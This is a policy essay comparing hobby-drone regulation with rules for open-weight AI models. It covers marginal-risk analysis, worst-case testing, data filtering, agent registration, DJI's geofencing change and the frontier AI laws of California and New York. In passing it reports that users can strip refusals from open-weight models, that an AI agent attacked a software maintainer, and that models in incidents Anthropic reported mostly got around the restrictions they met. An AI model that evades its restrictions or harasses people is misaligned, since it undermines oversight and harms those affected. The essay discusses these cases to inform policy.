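
This barrier is weaker because people can rent the hardware by the hour, so someone who needs a large model for a weekend does not have to buy a server. Renting does involve a company again, through an account and a payment, but companies that rent out computers do not normally look at what their customers run on them.

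Small models are improving as well. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the leading closed models of 6 to 12 months before. If hacking ability followed the same pattern, models running on gaming computers would match Mythos Preview's between autumn 2026 and spring 2027. It may well take longer, because the estimate rests on general tests, and Kimi K3's results show that general scores can be a poor predictor of hacking skill.

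### Risk compared with what?

Even a capable model on a home computer adds to the risk only if its owner can do more harm with it than without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made this the basis of *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, the usual starting point for arguments about marginal risk. They ask anyone who claims that open-weight models are dangerous to work through six steps:

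1. Say what the threat is and who would carry it out.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of how much open-weight models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to published studies of misuse, they found the research too incomplete to establish the marginal risk for most threats. The studies often showed that a model would give out harmful information but did not check whether a search engine would also provide it.

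The added risk depends on the kind of harm. A fraudster who wants a convincing email gains little from an open-weight model, because a hosted chatbot will write a polite request for payment if the fraudster doesn't reveal its purpose. For biological weapons, the trial with novices in the summer of 2025 found no clear benefit even from the leading closed models with their filters off, so weaker open-weight models are unlikely to have helped novices much at the time.

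Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case where open-weight models add a lot of risk. Fake pictures existed before, but a good one took skill and hours of work, and hosted image generators can block requests for them. Free models that generate images of particular women removed both obstacles, and they run on an ordinary gaming computer. For hacking, the added risk is somewhere between small and large, and the evidence changes every few months.

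Critics of the marginal-risk argument usually object that comparisons go out of date, not to comparison itself. Figures from NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, show how quickly this can happen. On CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software flaws, the open-weight model DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, scored 26.7%. Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, scored 50.5%. An analyst who had found a negligible risk in R1 would have had to redo the assessment before the end of the year.

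The choice of baseline can also make a growing risk look small. Suppose, for illustration, that each new open-weight model makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous one did. After eight releases, the chance of success is 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, times what it was at the start. A developer that compares each new model only with those already available for download could truthfully report a small marginal risk every time.

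The fault is more in how people use the framework than in the framework itself, since an analyst can compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the world before any open-weight model could do the task. Underestimates of risk are harder to deal with, because a company can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. That is a reason to ask for stronger evidence before releasing a model's weights.

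### Testing for the worst case

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights cannot rely on its refusals, because users can remove them. A more useful test is to train the model to be as dangerous as possible and see what it can do. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to do as well as it could at tasks in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

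The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its own threshold for high risk. Compared with other open-weight models, it was slightly better at some biology tasks but did not advance the state of the art by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The method is sound and better than testing only the version of the model that refuses harmful requests. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result holds for only one date. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released only three months after gpt-oss, scored higher on CVE-Bench (50.5% against 42.2%), although gpt-oss did better on Cybench, another hacking test. The result also depends on how hard the developer tries, and outsiders have unlimited time to find a better way to train or equip a published model.

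Governments have no product to sell when they test a model, but they usually test Chinese open-weight models around the time of release or later. The assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July 2026, four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September, after the model's release. Fasano and colleagues cite its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. After the release, a government could warn defenders but could not stop people from running the model on their own computers.

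The private security firm Irregular reached a similar view of GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. Counting a single success is a generous standard for a tool that has to work reliably, but less so for an attacker, who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

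The best evidence against a large added risk is that nothing terrible seems to have happened. Blanco reports that on 6 October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert could point to no serious attack publicly attributed to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. It does count against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks. But a month is short, and a victim can rarely tell which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on the attacker's own machine. A few serious attacks could have taken place without anyone connecting them to GLM-5.3.

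### Leaving hacking out of the training data

Because users can remove a model's refusals, some developers try to prevent it from learning dangerous material. This has worked fairly well in small experiments. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. The models had little knowledge of the missing subject but kept their other abilities. They also resisted relearning it when trained further on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed, far more than it usually takes to undo a refusal.

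The filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the request, so a person with the right documents could get help understanding them. This matters more for a trained biologist who knows what to look for than for a novice.

Moonshot has tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before it published the model's weights. Moonshot said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out attacks, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026).

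A filtered model can still be better at hacking than its predecessor if the rest of its training adds more skill than the filtering removes. To judge the gain in safety, an outsider would need to compare K3.1 Pro with an unfiltered version of itself and with Kimi K3 on the same test.

The way Moonshot built the model may limit what filtering can achieve. According to Moonshot's Kimi website, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a great deal of additional training. Filtering the additional material could not remove what K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered all the training data from the start. Hacking is also harder than the biology of dangerous viruses to separate from useful skills. A model that can find and repair a fault in a large program already has much of the skill needed to exploit one. K3.1 Pro is very good at programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test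 of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

Hacking material is also easy to find online, so somebody could train the model on it again. Training a model of this size takes much more hardware than running it, so almost no hobbyists could do it. A criminal group or a government could afford the hardware and then share the retrained model.

### What people gain from open weights

The features that make open-weight models hard to control are often the reason people want them. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can ask about an illness, a debt or a failing marriage without leaving a record with any company. A lawyer or doctor can use one without sending client or patient files to another company's computers. Nobody else can raise the price, change the model's behaviour or switch it off.

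Open weights also help research. Outside scientists can look inside the model, repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same version and publish faults that its developer might have preferred to keep quiet. Nobel and colleagues write that with a closed model, outsiders can only trust the company's word. But they also think that supporters exaggerate the comparison with open-source software. The weights do not show what data a model was trained on, so outsiders can often find a fault without being able to trace its cause. Mozilla checked 16 prominent open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data.

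Defenders also use open-weight models. A small company without access to the best closed models can test its own systems with GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues, who are otherwise alarmed by the model, acknowledge this benefit. The developers of closed models choose which organisations get the head start those models give.

Competition is easier to measure. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model in September 2026 scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. Publishing weights can also help a developer that has too little computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the customers Moonshot has to turn away.

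Some people value open models mainly because they don't want to depend on a few large companies. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America. Mozilla gives several examples. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model and published its data and code along with the weights. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on the phone itself, without a signal.

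Size does not neatly separate useful models from harmful ones. The worry about hacking mostly concerns models that need a rack of data-centre chips, rather than those that fit on a phone, but the models used to make sexual deepfakes are small. Many of the people who could use a large model to attack a hospital's network could also use it to find the network's vulnerabilities before an attacker does.

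## Which drone rules for hobbyists could work for private AI use?

Most rules for hobby drones have some counterpart in AI, but many work because a drone is a physical object. In Terre Haute, Indiana, ASSURE's receivers picked up a drone that took off near a fast-food restaurant and flew over a federal prison and then the county jail. The researchers did not know whether the pilot had permission, but a police officer with the same data would have known where to look for the pilot. A person who runs an open-weight model at home gives off no signal that police could use in this way.

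The table lists the main differences between drones and models, and how each affects the argument about private use.

| Difference | Case for covering private use | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A drone is in one place, but people can copy a model without limit | Stronger, because one upload can lead to harm in many places | Harder, because deleting one copy leaves the rest |
| People can see a drone, but a model runs unseen | Slightly stronger, because victims get no warning | Much harder |
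| Mass and speed limit a drone's damage, but a model has no such ceiling | Stronger for the most capable models | Little changed |
| A drone mostly flies and films, but a model serves many purposes | Weaker, because a broad rule would burden a lot of harmless use | Harder, because the same request can be innocent or criminal |

Copying adds the most to the case for regulating private use, but it also makes enforcement harder. A government could therefore have better reasons to regulate private AI use than hobby flying but be less able to do so.

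### Registration

Registering a drone links a number on the aircraft to a person's name. For hosted models, the nearest equivalent is a user account, which most services already require. A law could also make companies check their customers' identities, at least for the most powerful tools.

Registration would achieve little for downloaded models. Every copy of a model is identical, so there is no serial number to register, and an owner can make another copy in minutes. The government could ask people to declare their downloads, but it would have no way to find those who did not. Compliance has been a problem with drones too, since some of the operators the FAA fined had never registered.

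A register of AI agents is more promising, because an agent has to use other people's websites to get anything done. If the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer, had registered it, the maintainer could have complained to the registrar, who would have known the operator's name. But a hobbyist can start a hundred agents and delete them the same day. Websites would also have to turn away unregistered agents, or people would have little reason to register.

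Registration reduces privacy more for AI users than for drone owners. The FAA's register holds a hobbyist's name and address, but no record of what they film. A chatbot account in a verified name can link a person to years of private questions.

### The safety test

The free test for recreational flyers addresses a real problem, since most of the rule-breakers the FAA identified in its own study had not known they were breaking a rule. It is less clear how much flyers learn from the test. ASSURE's researchers think hobbyists probably know less about the rules and hazards than Part 107 pilots, mainly because the recreational test is less demanding, but they did not test anyone's knowledge. They also recommend that both groups learn to recognise helicopter landing sites, which the usual planning maps leave out.

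An AI version might be a 20-minute course that people take before they let an agent send email, spend money or publish anything. This would have suited MJ Rathbun's operator, whose instructions seem to have been careless rather than malicious. A company that hosts agents could easily require the course at sign-up. Someone who installs an open-source agent at home could skip it, though many people would probably take a course this short if the installer offered it.

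A safety course for private AI users would not stop a man from making sexual deepfakes of a former girlfriend, because he already knows it is harmful. It would also go out of date faster than the safety test for hobby drone pilots. The 400-foot altitude limit has hardly changed in a decade, but advice on what an AI agent can safely do unsupervised might last only a few months.

### Remote ID

One possible counterpart to Remote ID, the signal a drone broadcasts in flight, is content marking, a label or hidden pattern showing that AI made an image, recording or text. The EU already requires providers to make AI output detectable. A mark can warn viewers that a video is fake, but it usually identifies the tool rather than the person who used it, so it usually doesn't help the victim find who made the video.

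The other counterpart to Remote ID is an identifier that an AI agent presents to each website it visits. This is closer to what a drone does, and it could be easier to record, because an agent is already online and any website could log its identifier without new equipment. According to ASSURE, receivers pick up Remote ID from about ten miles away at most, and nobody records the signal where there is no receiver. The FAA considered making drones report over the internet as well, but dropped the idea after public opposition and technical problems.

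Marks on AI-generated images and identifiers for AI agents both depend on the user leaving them on. A person who runs an open-weight image model can remove the step that adds the mark, and someone who runs an agent at home can give it a false identifier or none. Drones have a milder form of this problem. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), owners of drones under 250 grams can turn off the identification signal.

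Even an identifier that works raises the question of who may look up its owner. Stanley (2026), in *Drones For Them But Not For Us?*, a paper from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), explains that the public can see a nearby drone's number, but only the authorities can find out who owns it. Drone companies want the option of using a temporary number for each flight, so that a bystander could not tell whether today's drone was the same as yesterday's. Stanley opposes this for companies and the police, whose drones he thinks the public should be able to identify.

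A number that only the authorities can trace seems a reasonable compromise for private users of AI agents. A website could block a misbehaving agent by its number, and the owner would stay anonymous unless a court or regulator asked for the name. Anyone harmed by an agent would depend on the authorities knowing how to use the system. In 2024, local police in the United States mostly did not know how to use the equivalent system for drones.

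The FAA also took more than three years to start enforcing the drone rule. It published the rule in January 2021 with a deadline of September 2023, then delayed enforcement until March 2024 because add-on equipment was scarce and it had not processed many applications for exempt flying sites. A similar timetable for AI agents would span several generations of models.

### Permission to fly near airports

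A hobbyist who wants to fly in controlled airspace needs authorisation, which an automated system called LAANC can often give immediately. The closest AI equivalent is verified access, where a company offers a dangerous capability only to people it has checked, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Verified access covers the worst risks without restricting ordinary users, but it cannot control an open-weight model after release.

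Deciding whom to approve is also harder with AI. A flight path close to a runway is dangerous whoever is flying, so LAANC can use a map to approve or reject the flight. The danger of a request to find weaknesses in a hospital's network depends on who is asking and why, so a company has to investigate the person, which takes longer and is easier to get wrong.

Even the drone map has errors. ASSURE found that pilots could get automatic approval to fly up to 100 feet above the main helicopter pad of a hospital in Daytona Beach, Florida, because the FAA's maps do not seem to account for such pads. An automatic check on AI requests would likewise miss any danger missing from its list.

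The FAA has also proposed a restriction that protects places directly. sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) reports that facilities with critical infrastructure could apply for a "virtual no trespassing sign" over their own land, generally from the ground up to 400 feet. Similarly, a power company could post a machine-readable notice declaring its systems off limits to AI agents. This might stop an agent that obeys such notices but whose owner had not thought about the matter. It would be a weak defence against other agents, because in the incidents Anthropic reported in October 2026, the company's models mostly found a way around the restrictions they met.

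### The weight threshold

Recreational drones of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less escape registration and Remote ID. Weight is a sensible measure of danger to people on the ground because it is part of the formula for the energy of an impact:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

At the same speed, a 55-pound drone hits with 100 times the energy of a 0.55-pound one. Anyone with a kitchen scale can check whether a drone is over the weight limit.

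The threshold works less well for collisions in the air, where most of the speed comes from the aircraft. A light drone hitting a plane at 150 miles per hour would have about 14 times the energy of one of the same weight falling on someone at 40 miles per hour, because energy rises with the square of speed ((150 ÷ 40)² ≈ 14). The drone that put a firefighting plane out of service in Los Angeles in January 2025 was, according to Engadget, a DJI model under 250 grams.

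For AI, a law could set the threshold by the computing power used in training, by the number of parameters or by what a model can do in tests. The first two are easy to measure but, like a drone's weight, reflect only some of the danger. Large models are generally better at hacking, but the models people use to make sexual deepfakes run on a gaming computer and would fall below almost any size limit. Size also becomes a worse guide over time because models small enough for a home computer improve every year, whereas a 250-gram drone will do about as much damage to a window in 2030 as it does now.

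Manufacturers design products to fit under thresholds. The Antigravity A1, a new camera drone, weighs 249 grams, according to DroneXL. AI developers could likewise stop training just short of a limit, and users could then add abilities with far less computing power than the original training took.

A capability test avoids most of these problems because it measures the dangerous skill itself. But it is slower and costs more, and people can dispute how hard the testers tried. A private user could not run one at home, so the duty to test would have to fall on the developer.

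### Community guidelines

Hobby flyers must follow the safety guidelines of a recognised community organisation. The closest AI equivalents are model-sharing sites, such as Hugging Face and Civitai, which set their own rules for uploads. A government could approve those rules, as the FAA recognises model aircraft associations, and require anyone who publishes a model to follow them.

In some ways a sharing site has more power than a flying club. It can remove a model so that no one else can download it there, while a club cannot stop a member from flying from his own garden. The site can also see which models are popular and check those first.

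But members of a flying club watch each other fly and will tell off a newcomer who does something stupid. The people who run a site for sharing AI models see what is uploaded but don't know what others do with it at home. Clubs that want federal recognition must also be non-profit, while a large sharing site may be a business that benefits from popular uploads. The deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai suggest that a government should not simply leave the rules to the site. Someone who publishes models can also move to another site if they dislike the rules, whereas a model aircraft flyer may have only one club field within an hour's drive.

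### How DJI replaced its no-fly zones with warnings

Manufacturers can also build limits into the product. The Chinese company DJI, which makes most of the drones flown in the United States, introduced geofencing in 2013. According to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, a drone would not take off inside a restricted zone, and one that flew towards the edge of a zone slowed down and hovered.

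Jalopnik's *DJI Will No Longer Stop You From Flying Your Drone Over Airports* notes that the FAA does not require manufacturers to lock pilots out of no-fly zones. Whether a drone had this protection therefore depended on its brand. In November 2015, Fortune reported that DJI's rival 3D Robotics had just added a geofence, while smaller companies supported the idea but had not fully put it into practice.

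The best evidence on whether geofencing worked comes from Tampa, Florida. For *Evaluating small UAS operations and national airspace system* (2019), Wallace and colleagues used a DJI receiver to record 258 drone detections over 19 days, then compared the locations with DJI's map. The company had four kinds of zone at the time:

| Type of zone | What the drone did | Detections |
| --- | --- | --- |
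| Restricted | Blocked the flight | 0 |
| Authorisation | Blocked the flight unless the pilot unlocked it | 2 |
| Enhanced warning | Showed a warning that the pilot had to acknowledge | 129 |
| Warning | Showed a warning | 227 |

(The zones overlap, so the figures add up to more than 258.) Wallace and colleagues concluded that geofencing is effective only if it restricts the flight in some way.

The counts of zero under the strictest blocks are more convincing than the large counts where pilots only got a warning. The 129 detections do not show what share of pilots ignore warnings, because pilots who read a warning and decided not to fly were not detected. Some of those who flew may also have had permission. But many drones clearly still flew near airports despite the warnings, and there is no sign that anyone got past the strictest blocks.

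On 13 January 2025, DJI stopped blocking flights in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that its restricted zones would become "enhanced warning zones", based on the FAA's maps, where the app alerts pilots but lets them decide whether to fly. Some European countries had used this system since January 2024. DJI extended it to its remaining markets in November 2025, according to DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025).

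DJI gave practical reasons for the change. A pilot could get instant approval from the FAA's system and still have to wait while DJI staff reviewed a request to unlock the drone. According to DroneDJ, the review could take hours or days, even for emergency services. DJI's zones also followed an international standard for airports that did not always match the FAA's map. Some pilots mistook an unlocked geofence for legal permission to fly, as one hobbyist told NASA he had.

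Critics suspected DJI of retaliating against the US government. In *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, Moore points out that the announcement came ten days after the Commerce Department took a step towards banning the company's drones. DJI denied any political motive, and the earlier change in Europe supports its account.

Nobody seems to know how much the change has affected safety. Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy department, wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had made aviation safer. ASSURE predicted more flights into protected areas, but its study had ended before the update. DJI said there was no evidence of greater risk in Europe but gave no figures. The Los Angeles collision happened a few days before the update, so it can't show the update's effect. Moore thought at the time that a geofence might have made no difference, since the plane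 seemed to have stayed outside the areas temporarily closed to other aircraft.

### What the change means for AI safeguards

DJI kept its geofence for more than eleven years without being legally required to, so voluntary safeguards can be worth having. But the company was free to remove it with a software update when its priorities changed. AI developers are similarly free to drop many of their own safeguards. For example, Moonshot chose to remove hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could include such material when training its next model.

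DJI also argued that regulators had had a decade to require geofencing and had instead made the pilot responsible, with Remote ID to help enforce the rules. This suggests that regulating users gives manufacturers a reason to do less themselves. After DJI relaxed its geofencing, American hobbyists still had a legal duty to stay out of no-fly zones. If an AI developer in Europe dropped a safeguard that the law did not require, private users would be bound only by criminal law and other general rules, because they have no deployer's duties.

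The Tampa results also bear on how an AI safeguard should work. A chatbot that prints a warning and then answers the question resembles an enhanced warning zone, and will probably do little to stop a user who has already decided what he wants. A refusal is more like a restricted zone, and has the same drawback of blocking people with good reasons. A security researcher whose employer has approved a test may have to wait for a model company's permission, much as authorised pilots waited for DJI's.

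DJI could send new maps and limits to drones it had already sold, provided that the owners connected to the internet and accepted the update. The developer of an open-weight model cannot send updates to the copies people have downloaded.

### What the rules cost hobbyists

An owner whose drone has no built-in Remote ID needs an add-on module, which DroneXL prices at $89 to $327. In April 2025, about 317,000 recreational registrations listed no Remote ID equipment. If each of those registrants bought one module, they would spend $28 million to $104 million in total. Actual spending is probably much lower, because some have stopped flying, some fly only at exempt sites and some will ignore the rule.

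DroneXL, which is openly on the hobbyists' side, also complains that a module weighs between 1.5 and 32 grams, enough to push a light drone over the 250-gram limit and bring it under the registration rule. A hobbyist with a drone that light does not need a module, so the problem mainly affects people who also use the drone for work, where Remote ID is compulsory at any weight. Those who would rather not buy a module can fly at about 1,900 exempt sites associated with the largest model aircraft organisation, or at hundreds of others, but the sites are unevenly spread and can be a long way from a city.

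AI rules could impose similar burdens. An identity check or a short course takes a user a few minutes, while requiring approved hardware or a hosted service would deprive some people of the privacy they wanted when they chose an open-weight model.

### The ACLU's objection

Stanley argues more broadly that American drone policy is producing a technology that works for the police and big companies but not for ordinary people. He says officials are gaining broad powers to ban, seize and destroy drones, with few protections for journalists or anyone else with a legitimate purpose. The FAA expects mostly companies to use its planned rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, and would let private firms manage the traffic. Those firms could decide whether a delivery drone or a news crew gets the airspace over a protest. At least 1,500 police departments have drone programmes, and people on the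 ground cannot find out whose drone is above them.

Drones are also becoming harder to buy. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new foreign-made drones from sale on national security grounds (ASIS International, *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*). Existing drones stayed legal, but *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) describes a proposal to extend the ban to some approved models, including those with thermal cameras. Stanley writes that before the ban, the American version of an $800 DJI drone already cost three times as much and performed worse. That price is usually too high for a teenager, though a police department may be able to pay it.

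The ban also hurts the police, which weakens his argument in one respect. By his own account, DJI had about 80% of the public safety market, and officers have complained to him that losing its drones would cripple their work. The ban comes from a dispute with China more than from a plan to favour one kind of user.

Even so, his objection applies to several of the AI measures. Verified access tends to favour organisations that can prove who they are and why they need a tool. A bank's security team will pass the check more easily than a self-taught 19-year-old who finds and reports software flaws for fun. If these rules give police forces and large companies the strongest models and private users weaker ones, the gap between them will grow. Someone investigating a company or a police force could need the strongest models as much as the organisation under investigation does. Stanley's drone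 example is an amateur photographer in Texas whose pictures revealed that a slaughterhouse was releasing pigs' blood into a river.

### The safety reply

The argument for the drone rules is that a flight can endanger others whatever the pilot intends. GAO warns that unauthorised flights near airports, "whether errant or malicious", threaten safety and security and can delay aircraft. The man whose drone hit the firefighting plane only wanted to see the fire damage. According to DroneDJ, he received 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention and a $156,000 fine, but these penalties came too late to keep the plane in service during the fires.

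Stanley accepts that the security threats are real and that many places should be closed to drones. But he thinks malicious flights are extremely rare, and reports that security officials told him they could resolve virtually all illegal flights by finding the pilot and "giving them a talking-to". That is a good argument against heavy penalties and broad powers to shoot drones down. It is also an argument for Remote ID, which helps officers find the pilot.

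The same reply supports some AI rules better than others. An AI agent can harass a stranger even if its owner didn't intend it to, so there is a good case for making owners traceable. Checks on access to the most dangerous hacking or biology tools are also easy to defend, since most private users would never ask for them. Requiring everyone who runs a model at home to register is much harder to justify on safety grounds, because the burden would fall on the careful majority and a person planning a crime could simply not register.

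## Can private AI risk be reduced without regulating private users?

A government can reduce the harm done by people who use AI at home without requiring them to pass tests or register. It can place duties on the companies that build the models, punish harmful acts whoever commits them, or require intermediaries such as model-sharing sites and payment firms to stop helping people do harm. The United States is trying parts of all three approaches, but its rules for developers deal almost entirely with disasters, and its newest criminal law on AI deals with sexual images.

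### Regulating the largest developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for the most advanced AI should apply mainly to the large companies that develop it, rather than to particular models or uses. It compares these companies to banks. American regulators supervise much of what a bank does because its products change constantly and a failure in its processes can quickly make a safe product risky. With drugs, regulators can approve each product separately, since a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a drug that has already left the factory more dangerous.

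Ball and Ramakrishnan object that rules on use burden too many people. An unsuccessful Texas bill from 2025, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments from businesses whose AI had a material effect on someone's access to a job, a loan or a similar service. They think even an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write one, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users are also poorly placed to notice a fault that arose in training, such as a tendency to deceive. Both points apply more strongly to private individuals, who have no compliance department.

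Rules that apply to particular models usually rely on the computing power used in training, and the usual threshold is 10²⁶ operations. California's governor vetoed a bill based on that figure in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many larger models at mathematics and coding because it spent more time working through each question. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid these problems, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

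Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest a threshold based on spending. In their illustration, the law would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending between subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already know how to deal with that, and it would be easy to notice in an industry with so few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between the possible duties, which could range from publishing safety information to the constant inspections that nuclear power stations face.

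A spending threshold exempts nearly every private user, along with any developer that can produce a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the largest developers may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the most advanced ones. Governments might then consider limits on using or possessing powerful models, which would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They admit they have no very good answer, and recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

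That concession has since become more important. In August 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close to matching the hacking ability of a closed model that Anthropic had announced that spring. For hacking, then, duties on the leading companies can give defenders some months to prepare but cannot permanently keep the ability from private users.

### What California and New York require

California was the first state to pass a law of this kind. New York and Illinois have followed, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, uses thresholds for both computing power and company size. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer and its affiliates also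 had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has most of the same requirements. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations.

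Both laws can apply to open-weight models. California counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits a public download. A large developer must therefore publish a summary of its risk assessment no later than the day it releases the weights. This is useful, but it does not let California stop the release. The incident rules fit open-weight models less well. One kind of reportable incident is an "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but a modification that the model's licence permits is authorised.

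Foreign developers are not exempt either. California's definition does not mention nationality, and New York's law covers developers that make their models available in the state, as a Chinese company presumably does if people there can download its model. But a fine would be harder to collect from a foreign company that only publishes model files than from one that sells subscriptions to Americans, which could lose that business if it refused to pay.

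People who modify models are almost entirely outside both laws. California's law counts the computing power used to make the original model when determining whether a modified model is covered, but it covers the person who modified it only if they themselves have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. A home graphics card performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 32,000 years to reach it. New York's law likewise excludes companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, so a site like Hugging Face has no duties as a host.

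The larger limitation is that these laws focus on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping control. A model that helped 10,000 men make sexual images of women they knew would not meet this definition, because each case is a separate incident and none involves any of these three behaviors.

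California's legislature recognised at least part of the gap. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

With these thresholds, such duties will almost never fall on volunteers and university groups, although supporters of open-source AI often object that they will and that these groups have no lawyers. When a frontier developer with revenue under $500 million releases a model, California requires it to publish little more than a web address, a way to get in touch, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. The developer can include these in the description page that most developers publish anyway. The objection would be stronger against a law that covered the models used for deepfakes, which would need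 a much lower threshold.

### Blocking a release

Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three pending bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Blocking matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous.

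The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. Trahan has since proposed a revised version. The July version uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds two tiers based on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay from the same month, estimates that the top tier would cover about five companies.

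The July text deals with open weights more directly than the state laws do. It gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so a company that had safely offered a model through its own website could not assume that publishing the weights was equally safe. It also defines an acceptable level of risk as one that the model's expected benefits outweigh, so an open-weight developer could count the advantages to researchers and to people who want privacy.

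Under the bill, officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which works against its purpose. As training methods improve, developers can produce a given dangerous ability with less computing power, so a threshold that can only rise will miss more of the models with that ability.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would go further by putting government testers inside AI companies and requiring models to meet government standards before internal use as well as release. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Open-weight models have lately been about four months behind closed ones, so an open-weight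 model as capable as today's best could be on the internet more than a year before those standards applied.

The table compares the measures whose thresholds are specific enough to apply to a particular developer.

| | Threshold | Open-weight releases | Foreign developers | People who modify a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustration | More than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research | Covered if the developer spends enough | No exclusion | Only if they spend that much |
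| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Covered | No exclusion | Only if their own training uses that much computing power |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations; more duties from $500 million in revenue | Covered if available in New York | Covered if the model is available in New York | Not if they only build on someone else's model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $50 million in revenue with $1 billion in AI spending, and again above $5 billion with $10 billion | Covered; releasing weights can require a new assessment | Covered if they operate in US interstate or foreign commerce | Only if they train at that scale |

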